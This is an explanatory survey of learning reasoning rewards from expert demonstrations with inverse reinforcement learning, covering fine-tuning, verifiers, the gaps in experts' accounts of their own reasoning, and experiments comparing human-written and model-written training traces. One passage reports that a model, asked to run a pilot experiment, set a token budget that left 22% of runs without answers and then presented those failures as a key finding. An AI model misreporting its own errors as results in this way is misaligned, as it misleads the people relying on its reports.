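# Human expert reasoning traces as demonstrations for learning reasoning rewards

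## Learning a reward for reasoning from expert demonstrations

Developers train language models to write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. When a computer program can check the answers, developers can use the results to guide training. Otherwise, one alternative is to collect solutions from skilled people, infer a reward from them (a numerical score that is higher for better reasoning), and train the model to increase that score. Researchers call the inference step inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an idea that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000.

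A trace is a sequence of reasoning steps, written by a person or a model, that leads to an answer. An expert trace comes from a skilled human, but research papers often use "expert" more loosely to mean any source worth imitating, frequently a stronger language model.

### How a model writes a trace and how training changes it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it takes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Midway through 17 × 6, after "60 +", a model might put 0.9 on "42" and spread the rest over other continuations. The model, seen as this probability distribution over the next token, is the policy. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards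 from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole trace y, given a prompt x, as a product over its T tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here θ denotes the model's adjustable parameters, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A mistake in the second line therefore becomes part of the input for every later line.

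The simplest way to use expert traces is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict each token of a trace from the expert's preceding tokens. SFT maximizes the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y_t)$ over the expert's tokens. Each token counts equally, so a connective like "hence" has as much weight as the key idea in a proof.

During SFT, the model only continues the expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an error that no expert made, the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives this mismatch between training and use as one reason to go beyond imitation.

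How much this matters depends on how far the expert's text lies from the model's own habits. Perplexity measures that distance. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability that the model gives to a text's tokens, and two three-token texts are enough to show how it behaves:

- Token probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5: perplexity = (0.125)^(−1/3) = 2.
- Token probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.004: perplexity = (0.001)^(−1/3) = 10.

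A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. A single unexpected token in the second text raises the perplexity fivefold. Text that is improbable under the policy is off-distribution, and Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that human expert solutions are off-distribution for current models almost by nature. SFT also pushes hardest on the least probable tokens, because its gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. That factor is 0.5 for the familiar tokens above and 0.996 for the unexpected one.

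In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own traces, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, and training favours the successful trace over the rest. Because the model trains on the kind of text it will later have to continue, the mismatch between training and use mostly disappears.

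The method fails when every attempt is wrong. If all four attempts score zero, their average is also zero, so no attempt scores above average and the model learns nothing. Researchers track this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When pass@k is near zero even for large k, reinforcement learning has almost no correct answers to reinforce. Mendes and colleagues point out that these are the problems from which one would most like the model to learn. An expert trace supplies a correct line of reasoning that the model could not find by sampling.

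### What a reward can score

An outcome reward scores only the final answer of a trace, while a process reward scores individual steps or tokens. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct and earns full outcome reward. A good process reward would penalize the crossing-out, because the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

Fanconi and colleagues put both kinds into one formula. Let $r_t$ be the score of the t-th token, computed by a function with adjustable parameters φ, and let $m_t$ be a switch that is 1 where the score counts and 0 where it does not:

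$$R_\phi(y) = \frac{m_1 r_1 + m_2 r_2 + \dots + m_T r_T}{T}$$

This is an outcome reward if the switch is on only at the last token, and the densest kind of process reward if it is on at every token. Dividing by T prevents traces from getting a higher reward just because they are longer.

Most successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has used outcome rewards from a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether an answer is right. Test suites do this for code, answer keys for arithmetic, and proof checkers for mathematics written in a formal language. Verifiers are scarce for other kinds of work. Cai and colleagues say analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis lack them, mainly because nobody can fully specify the criteria and acceptable answers vary widely.

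In law and medicine, a program can check only part of the work. It can mark a multiple-choice medical exam or confirm that the precedents in a legal brief exist, but it cannot tell whether the brief argues well. Real outcomes don't help much either, since a patient may recover despite a poor treatment plan and a sound argument may lose in court. Even if developers could collect these outcomes quickly, a reward based on them would sometimes favor bad reasoning over good.

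Without a verifier, developers can also ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward to the choices, though Cai and colleagues describe this as slow and expensive. Or they can pay professionals to write detailed marking criteria. Learning from demonstrations is attractive because it needs only examples of work done well, without comparisons or marking criteria.

### Why developers still want expert traces

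Human demonstrations may still be useful even though language models now prove major theorems, because theorems are close to the ideal case for a verifier and models perform worse on work that is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compared six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

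In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A competent researcher would catch this mistake and probably write down why it was wrong, whereas a check of the final answer would not reliably catch it.

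This is one small organisation grading against its own expectations, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. The Remote Labor Index, a broader measure in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, also shows a gap between AI agents and professionals. It measures how often human evaluators judge an agent's work on a real freelance project to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index appeared and later reached 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The gap is shrinking quickly, but neither study tests whether expert traces would close it.

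Developers are spending as if human expertise helps. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays around 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. The market-research firm Sacra estimates in *Mercor* that the company's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026.

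It is less clear how much of this money is spent on reasoning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces a recruiting email that also offers work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes the lawyers and doctors on such contracts as graders. A reference answer may well contain reasoning, but because these jobs mainly involve writing answers and grading, their hourly rates are little guide to the price of a reasoning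 trace.

The one figure in the research literature that looks like such a price is not supported by its cited source. Mendes and colleagues write that expert solutions "could cost upwards of $1,000 per sample" and cite a 2025 Scientific American article, *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, which does not contain that number. The article reports that mathematicians building a benchmark for Epoch AI would earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's model o4-mini could not solve. That payment is for difficult questions, and a written solution is at most a by-product. A thousand dollars is still a believable order of magnitude, since two and a half hours at the attorneys' rate cost exactly that, but it is a guess rather than a measured cost.

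Mendes and colleagues also avoided the expense of commissioning solutions. They took 669 Olympiad proofs, with permission, from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, and 417 solutions to competition problems from a community wiki. Cai and colleagues call demonstrations abundant and mention highly rated answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Careful solutions are expensive to commission, but others are available cheaply because people have already written them to teach students or help strangers.

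### The inverse reinforcement learning objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. IRL runs the other way. Cai and colleagues define it as recovering a reward function under which an observed expert's behaviour is near-optimal. For reasoning traces, Fanconi and colleagues state the problem as a contest over a single quantity, the gap between the average reward of expert traces and the average reward of the policy's traces:

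$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y^E \sim p_E}\big[R_\phi(y^E)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(y)\big]$$

The symbol $y^E$ stands for an expert trace, $p_E$ for the distribution that produces such traces, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Fitting the reward means adjusting φ to widen the gap between the average scores of the expert's traces and the policy's, so that the expert's score higher, while training the policy means adjusting θ to narrow that gap. Changing θ doesn't affect the expert's traces, so training can narrow the gap only by making the policy write traces that score higher. Training the policy is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of a verifier.

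Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the current reward gives expert traces 0.8 on average and the policy's traces 0.3. Refitting the reward might change these averages to 0.9 and 0.2, widening the gap from 0.5 to 0.7. The policy then trains against the new reward until its own average reaches perhaps 0.6, which narrows the gap to 0.3. The next reward can be fitted only to the differences that remain between the two sets of traces. If the policy wrote exactly as the expert does, every reward would give both the same average and the gap would be zero. The scores need a limited range, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would widen any gap tenfold without making the reward better at telling the traces apart.

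In practice the score comes from a critic, a model that learns to distinguish expert text from policy text, or good traces from bad. The critic may respond to the expert's style as readily as to the soundness of the steps. Training alternates between the critic and the policy. Unlike SFT, this produces a function that can score new traces. Fanconi and colleagues want to use it to train the policy, to choose among candidate traces when the model is in use, and to find the step where an argument first goes wrong.

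Fanconi and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that the demonstrations are samples from an unknown expert policy that is "approximately optimal under a latent reasoning reward". This means the expert's traces are nearly the best possible, as measured by the reward the method is meant to learn. Their experiments test this assumption only to a limited extent for human experts, because people wrote the demonstrations only for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. Language models wrote the demonstrations for the medical and general-science questions, and doctors checked the medical ones.

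The assumption is easiest to accept when the recorded behaviour is the activity of interest. A taxi driver who keeps taking the ring road at rush hour is choosing a route and experiencing the delay, so the choice is fair evidence of what the driver wants from a route, even if more than one reward would explain it. An expert who writes up a solution is choosing words for an examiner, a student or a client. The expert usually leaves out failed attempts and may also leave out steps that the reader can supply. The write-up could therefore be close to optimal as an explanation and still be a poor guide to the intended reasoning, which is the way of reaching and justifying the answer that the expert would endorse, whether or not it was written down.

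## What experts leave out when they write down their reasoning

In the Game of 24, a player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and has to make 24 from them by ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. A player who writes up the solution needs only one line:

> (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 6 × 4 = 24

While working on it, the same player might have said something like this (an invented transcript):

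> Four nines are thirty-six. Minus thirteen is twenty-three, so close, but I've still got the ten. Thirty-six minus ten, twenty-six, minus thirteen... thirteen, no. Thirteen plus ten is twenty-three again, and I'd need a one from the nine and the four. Can't. OK, what makes twenty-four? Six times four. Ten minus four is six. And thirteen minus nine, that's four. Yes.

The written line is easier to check and better for anyone who only wants an answer. But it omits three failed attempts and the step that solved the puzzle, which was to stop combining numbers and look for two factors of 24.

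Even the transcript has gaps. The player says that four nines are thirty-six without working it out, and never explains why six times four came to mind before three times eight. People can't say all of their thinking aloud, and they leave out more when they write it up. Developers who infer a reward from expert traces can use only what remains.

### Skills that have become automatic

Long practice makes a skill fast partly by taking it out of conscious attention. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how this affects surgeons' explanations. They filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching colonoscopy to junior residents, and told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible about steps and decisions. An analyst then interviewed each surgeon using cognitive task analysis, a structured method for drawing out the steps and judgements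 behind a skill. The team used the interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 steps and another of 16 decision points, such as how hard one can push without causing harm, and scored what each surgeon had said while teaching against both lists.

| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decision points mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
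| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers and knew that researchers were studying them, but they still left out more than half of the decisions.

The checklists are a weak standard because they came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), which covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, has a somewhat stronger design. The researchers interviewed three additional surgeons as well as the three teachers, and compiled a "gold standard" list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts omitted on average 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews they described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% with prompting, so they left out about a third even with a trained interviewer's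 help.

Results from six teachers at one university, all demonstrating manual procedures, can't be used to estimate how much mathematicians or lawyers omit, because their work consists largely of words. Still, the studies suggest that experts who try to explain everything are unlikely to succeed. Interviewing recovers some of what they omit, but Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work.

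Some evidence comes from maths tutoring, a more verbal skill. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and condensed their method into three steps. Cho and colleagues instead gave the language model GPT-4o a set of tutoring conversations, including replies by novices and experts, and had it infer the experts' method. GPT-4o wrote better replies with the inferred method than with the three steps from the interviews. Novice tutors, about 90 in each group, also came closer to expert scores with the inferred method.

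So the experts' replies contained something that their account of those replies left out, and much of it may have been tone. The scores covered how useful, caring and human each reply sounded, and Cho and colleagues found that the guidance mainly captured how experts communicate. GPT-4o also did the scoring, though the researchers compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors. The experiment is better evidence that experts don't fully describe their tone than that they don't fully describe their mathematical judgement.

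### Reasons supplied afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that when a researcher asks people about a step they don't remember, they usually offer a plausible reason instead of saying they don't know.

Their most relevant case is a problem-solving experiment that Maier ran in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The difficult solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked about the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, credited "imagery of monkeys swinging from trees". Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight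 on a cord, a cue he had shown to be useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

The professor's account would pass for a good expert trace because it is specific and leads straight to the answer. But it leaves out what probably prompted the idea.

Nisbett and Wilson also ran experiments. They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent, where the related answer was Tide. Across eight such word pairs, memorizing doubled the frequency of the related answer from 10% to 20%. Almost no student cited the word pairs as a reason, although nearly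 all could recall them. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their response, and they are right when the true cause is obvious. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has weaknesses, several of which they pointed out. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. A shopper might deny that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. A student who says they named Tide because it is famous may be giving a real reason, since the word pair only made an already likely answer more likely.

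Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, wrote the main reply. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, meaning the current contents of short-term memory. Errors arise when a researcher asks for something that the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon sorted verbal reports by how much processing comes between the thought and the words:

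- Level 1: the speaker voices something that is already in words, like "thirty-six".
- Level 2: the speaker puts into words something held in another form, like a picture of a swinging cord.
- Level 3: the speaker has to select or infer, for instance because the researcher wants reasons.

They argued that talking changes the course of thought only when the instructions require information the person would otherwise have ignored, which is a risk at Level 3. They also had an explanation for the kind of silence the surgeons later showed. A mental process becomes automatic with repetition, and its intermediate states become few or vanish, leaving nothing to report.

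The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might report accurately if interrupted in the middle of a process, and Ericsson and Simon agreed that people often have no access to their own motives. It is still unclear how much of the process of solving a hard problem people attend to, and the answer presumably differs between long division and a diagnosis made at a glance.

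Asking experts to "justify every step" is a Level 3 request. So was the instruction that surgeons name every decision, even though it included the words "think out loud". People who commission expert traces will get longer ones if their instructions demand more, but some of the added sentences will be the experts' guesses about what they must have been thinking.

Ericsson and Simon suggested a way to tell memories from guesses. If a player only answers yes when asked about using subgoals, the answer is weak evidence, because it is easy to say yes without remembering anything. If the player immediately names a particular subgoal, such as six times four, and it fits the rest of the solution, the answer most likely comes from memory.

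### What authors delete on purpose

Experts leave out some reasoning that they could report because the genre demands it. In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that a scientific paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misreporting facts. The paper presents the results without comment, as if nobody had been looking for them, and considers what they mean only in the discussion section. Medawar said that a scientist actually starts with a guess, which determines which experiments are worth doing and which observations are relevant, so a paper that withholds the guess until the end has the order backwards. He noted that editors often insist on this format, and he proposed putting the discussion first.

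Medawar offered no data and admitted to exaggerating. He also made an exception for deduction, where he thought discovering a theorem and proving it could be a single act. The puzzle above suggests this exception is narrow. Multiplying out (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) proves that it equals 24 but doesn't help in finding the expression.

Textbook solutions have the same defect when used as training text, because they leave out the process that produced them. Starting from this problem, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to produce both a chain of thought (a model's own trace) and the underlying reasoning needed to arrive at it. The models would first train on records of searches, each written out as a single text, and then train with reinforcement learning.

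Authors also skip steps that a competent reader can supply. These didactic shortcuts help the reader but, as a later section explains, hinder a model in training. A reader can often rebuild a skipped step from the lines on either side of it, but can't recover a deleted dead end that way. For example, the one-line solution doesn't show that the player began with four nines.

### Recording people while they think

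A recording made during the work avoids both the delay and the editing. Psychologists used such think-aloud studies heavily in the early decades of cognitive science but largely gave them up because coding the transcripts by hand took so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding. They had 640 people recruited online think aloud while playing the Game of 24 and obtained 4,947 usable attempts. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph in which each node is the set of numbers still available and each edge is an operation the player considered.

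Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in under two hours for $74. Its graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other, so they are more reliable for averages than for inferring how any one person reasoned.

The graphs contain material that a write-up lacks. Players considered more operations in failed attempts than in solved ones. They stated subgoals in only 9% of attempts, and most of these subgoals were products, like the six times four in the invented transcript. It isn't clear whether people rarely set subgoals or rarely mention them.

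Thinking aloud seems to affect puzzle solving only slightly. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the puzzles, while a silent control group of 60 solved 53% of the same puzzles, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Those who talked took about seven seconds longer per puzzle, and the same puzzles were hard for both groups. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. Silence was a bigger problem, as they discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant, even though a voice detector had reminded quiet players to speak.

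These players were members of the public. Two datasets from 2026 come closer to what developers of reasoning models need, though neither captures an expert thinking alone. *CrowdMath* (2026) collects online discussions in which several people work on open mathematical problems, including their partial ideas, failed attempts and corrections. However, the contributors write for one another, so each post contains reasoning they have already put into a form others can follow. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs conversations between people and language models with the thoughts those people reported having. It warns that reporting a thought, even after the task is over, can reshape the task, and it asks users of the data to treat the reports as "a conscious overlay on, rather than a transcript of, the underlying cognition".

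Money probably doesn't explain the lack of expert recordings. Wurgaft and colleagues' participants took a median of 34 minutes to finish the experiment. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered attorneys, a session that long would cost about $227. Real professional problems take much longer, but if a developer is already paying an expert to solve them, having the expert talk while working would add little to the cost.

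### How spoken human reasoning differs from model traces

Language models already write something that resembles a think-aloud, with false starts and self-corrections. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 spoken traces from online volunteers with 450 written traces from 15 models. All the traces were on the same 30 problems, which ranged from well-defined story problems to open-ended case analyses. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, breaking a problem into parts or backtracking.

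After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. The volunteers scored higher on awareness of the situation (by 21.6%) and awareness of their own knowledge and limits (by 7.5%). The models' higher rates overall may mean little because, as Li and colleagues point out, people leave well-practised steps unsaid. Omissions like those in the surgeons' teaching would lower the human counts here.

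Coherence is a useful sign of sound reasoning in a person's transcript but a poor one in a model's. On a scale up to 2, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in human traces that reached a correct answer and 1.02 in those that didn't. People who lose their way become incoherent and sometimes remark that they are bad at this sort of problem. For models the gap in coherence was only 0.18, but their wrong traces contained 71% less verification of individual steps than their right ones.

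As the problems became less structured, people talked more about their goals and their own limits, while models' traces contained less of both and less checking. Developers most want expert demonstrations for these less structured problems.

These results come from volunteers who weren't experts, working on problems that required no special knowledge. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and today's best may behave differently. For problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 judged correctness against a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a person who argued well for a different conclusion may have been marked wrong. But a smaller comparison had a similar result on coherence. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue the spoken thoughts of students using a tutoring program, and the paper's subtitle calls the continuations "overly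 coherent, verbose, and confident".

### What each kind of record can show

A polished solution is the best evidence of what an expert is prepared to defend, because the expert has chosen each line and removed whatever seemed wrong or irrelevant. But readers can't reliably infer from it how the expert found the answer, because many different searches, including a lucky first guess, can end in the same line of arithmetic.

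When experts explain their reasoning after the work is over, they mix memories with inferences, and the two look alike in writing. Specific intermediate results that fit the rest of the record are probably memories. General reasons are less likely to be memories, but they may still be useful. If a surgeon gives a good reason for withdrawing the scope, it can be the right reason to teach even if something else prompted the movement. It can also be part of the intended reasoning, since experts may endorse a reason they thought of only afterwards.

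A concurrent think-aloud records the order of events, the intermediate results and the dead ends, but it omits automatic steps and seldom includes reasons. It also records steps that the expert would disown. The player who started the puzzle with four nines, for example, would not recommend doing so, and a developer who treated the whole transcript as near-optimal behaviour would reward the wrong turns as well as the recovery from them. To learn both how an expert reaches an answer and how the expert justifies it, a developer would need a recording and a write-up of the same problem, and the expert's judgement of which parts of the recording to keep.

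## Training on human-written and on model-written reasoning

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested whether model-written solutions could replace human ones, then the usual material for teaching language models mathematics. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote solutions to competition problems, a program discarded those with wrong final answers, and the researchers trained the original model on the rest. This worked better than training on the human solutions. Because a model can supply many solutions to each problem and the human dataset had only one, the researchers also compared the two sources on about 5,000 problems, using one solution per problem from each. The model-written solutions again gave better results. A smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from a larger one's solutions than from human ones. Singh and colleagues suggested that model-written solutions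 work better because they are closer to what the model in training would write, but the researchers didn't measure closeness.

### Right answers, wrong answers and human solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, did measure it. They compared three kinds of training text:

- human-written solutions from published datasets;
- model-written traces that end in the right answer;
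- model-written traces that end in a wrong answer, which developers normally throw away.

The students (the models in training) were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with Gemma-2-9B in some experiments. The number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions. The problems came from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, MBPP (short Python programming tasks) and Countdown. Countdown is a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time, and no human solutions exist for it.

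Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model from the same family, generated most of the model traces. It attempted each training problem 64 times, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers then picked one right and one wrong attempt at random where they could. The table gives the students' accuracy on test problems after training.

| Test | Student | Human | Model, right answers | Model, wrong answers |
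|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |

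These are the best scores at any point in training, which inflates every entry. The order for Gemma-2-2B on MATH is still reliable. Over five repeat runs, the means were 16.2% for human traces, 22.3% for right-answer traces and 18.3% for wrong-answer traces, with standard deviations of at most 0.8 points.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception in mathematics. It solved 53% of the MATH problems before any training and 56% after training on human traces. No set of model traces raised its score above 56%, including its own traces and those of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Chandra and colleagues think it had little left to learn from these problems.

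For the weaker students, training on 7,500 human solutions worked about as well as putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH with either method, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19%.

The wrong-answer traces are plausible teaching material because many contain mostly sound steps. One problem asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. One trace reached the right answer, 9, by counting the same three programmes three times. Another split the problem into the correct cases but miscounted two of them and reached the wrong answer, 15. The researchers read ten right-answer traces by the Gemma teacher and judged the reasoning wrong in four. Of ten wrong-answer traces, six had only minor problems. Twenty traces are too few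 to estimate these rates reliably, but they illustrate that the final answer is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound.

Correct answers mattered more in Countdown, where a single mistake usually ruins the solution. Student models scored 34% to 38% when trained on traces that ended in correct answers, and 16% to 21% when trained on traces that ended in wrong ones.

To find out how much error a student tolerates, the researchers told the teacher to write thoroughly flawed solutions with invented formulas. In one of these, a question about scaling a lemonade recipe turns into a calculation with the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these traces with right-answer ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on MATH problems. Accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed, then to 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The untrained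 model scored 12%, so a full diet of nonsense did harm, while a quarter of nonsense still left the student level with human traces. (A later section takes up traces that are wrong by design in controlled tasks.)

A stronger model wrote the model-written traces in all these comparisons, so they compare human authors with a capable teacher that has one consistent style. The GSM8K sets held only 594 examples each, because the teacher got so few of those problems wrong, and the programming sets held 354. No student model had more than 9 billion parameters, and the scores count only final answers or passed tests. The MBPP texts are programs without any written reasoning.

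### Human solutions that imitate thinking aloud

The human solutions in MATH resemble textbook answers, and their authors weren't trying to show how they thought. Perhaps people would write better training text if someone asked them to. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried this with a group of volunteers, all former mathematics competitors who had become students, professors or engineers. (The workshop version has the title *Is Human-Written Data Enough?*.) The volunteers solved 50 problems of roughly competition to national-olympiad difficulty, and the team produced four versions of the solutions:

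1. The volunteers documented their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to imitate the style of reasoning models.
2. The solutions gained headings for each phase of the work, including "But wait..." where an approach failed.
3. A new part near the start tried special cases and simpler versions of the problem.
4. The steps moved into the order in which a solver might discover them, because the earlier versions often gave a conclusion before its reasons.

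The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version. For comparison, they trained it on 50 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, and on thousands of traces by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answers step by step but doesn't explore or check itself the way reasoning models do. Each trained model then attempted 256 competition problems 64 times.

| Training text | Number of examples | Average accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
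|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4 after editing by a model (two prompts) | 50 | 7.8% and 10.0% | 18.0% and 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (two prompts) | 2,499 and 4,953 | 12.3% and 11.5% | 14.8% and 14.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

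None of the volunteers' revisions helped, although each was a sensible response to a real difference between human and model writing. Length doesn't explain why the QwQ traces worked better. The human solutions averaged 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and the QwQ traces about 3,400, but training on a set of shorter QwQ traces, averaging 2,400 tokens, still gave 19.7% accuracy. Stock phrases don't explain it either, since accuracy was 18.7% after the researchers deleted the ten most common, such as "but wait". Training on QwQ traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%, which agrees with what Chandra and colleagues found.

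Du and colleagues suspect that 50 examples by several authors with different styles gave the model no stable pattern to learn. This is plausible, since accuracy rose when a model edited the solutions to be more uniform. The obvious test would be to train on solutions by a single author, which they didn't try. Alternatively, the model may have memorized the solutions, because training made 50 passes over them, though it made just as many over the QwQ traces.

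The paper also doesn't show whether training on the human solutions made Qwen2.5-32B worse or just failed to improve it, because it gives no score for the model without examples or training. With 20 QwQ traces in its prompt, the model scored 5.4%, about the same as after training on the volunteers' work.

The volunteers were also reconstructing their thinking. The fourth version puts the steps in an order in which a solver *might* have found them, and an author can write that afterwards without remembering the actual order. The experiment is therefore evidence against write-ups that imitate thinking aloud, but nobody has run the same comparison with recordings of experts at work.

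### Expert summaries in law

The nearest comparison for work without a verifier is between summaries. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained four Qwen3 models on summaries of the same 1,000 Canadian court opinions, written either by legal experts or by one of two models. They then had each trained model summarize other opinions and measured the share of expert-marked issues, reasons and conclusions that its summaries included.

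The smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 0.41 to 0.60 with the experts' summaries. The largest, with 8 billion, fell from 0.66 to 0.53. With model-written summaries, the largest student instead improved from 0.66 to 0.74 (GPT-5-mini) and 0.78 (Qwen3-14B).

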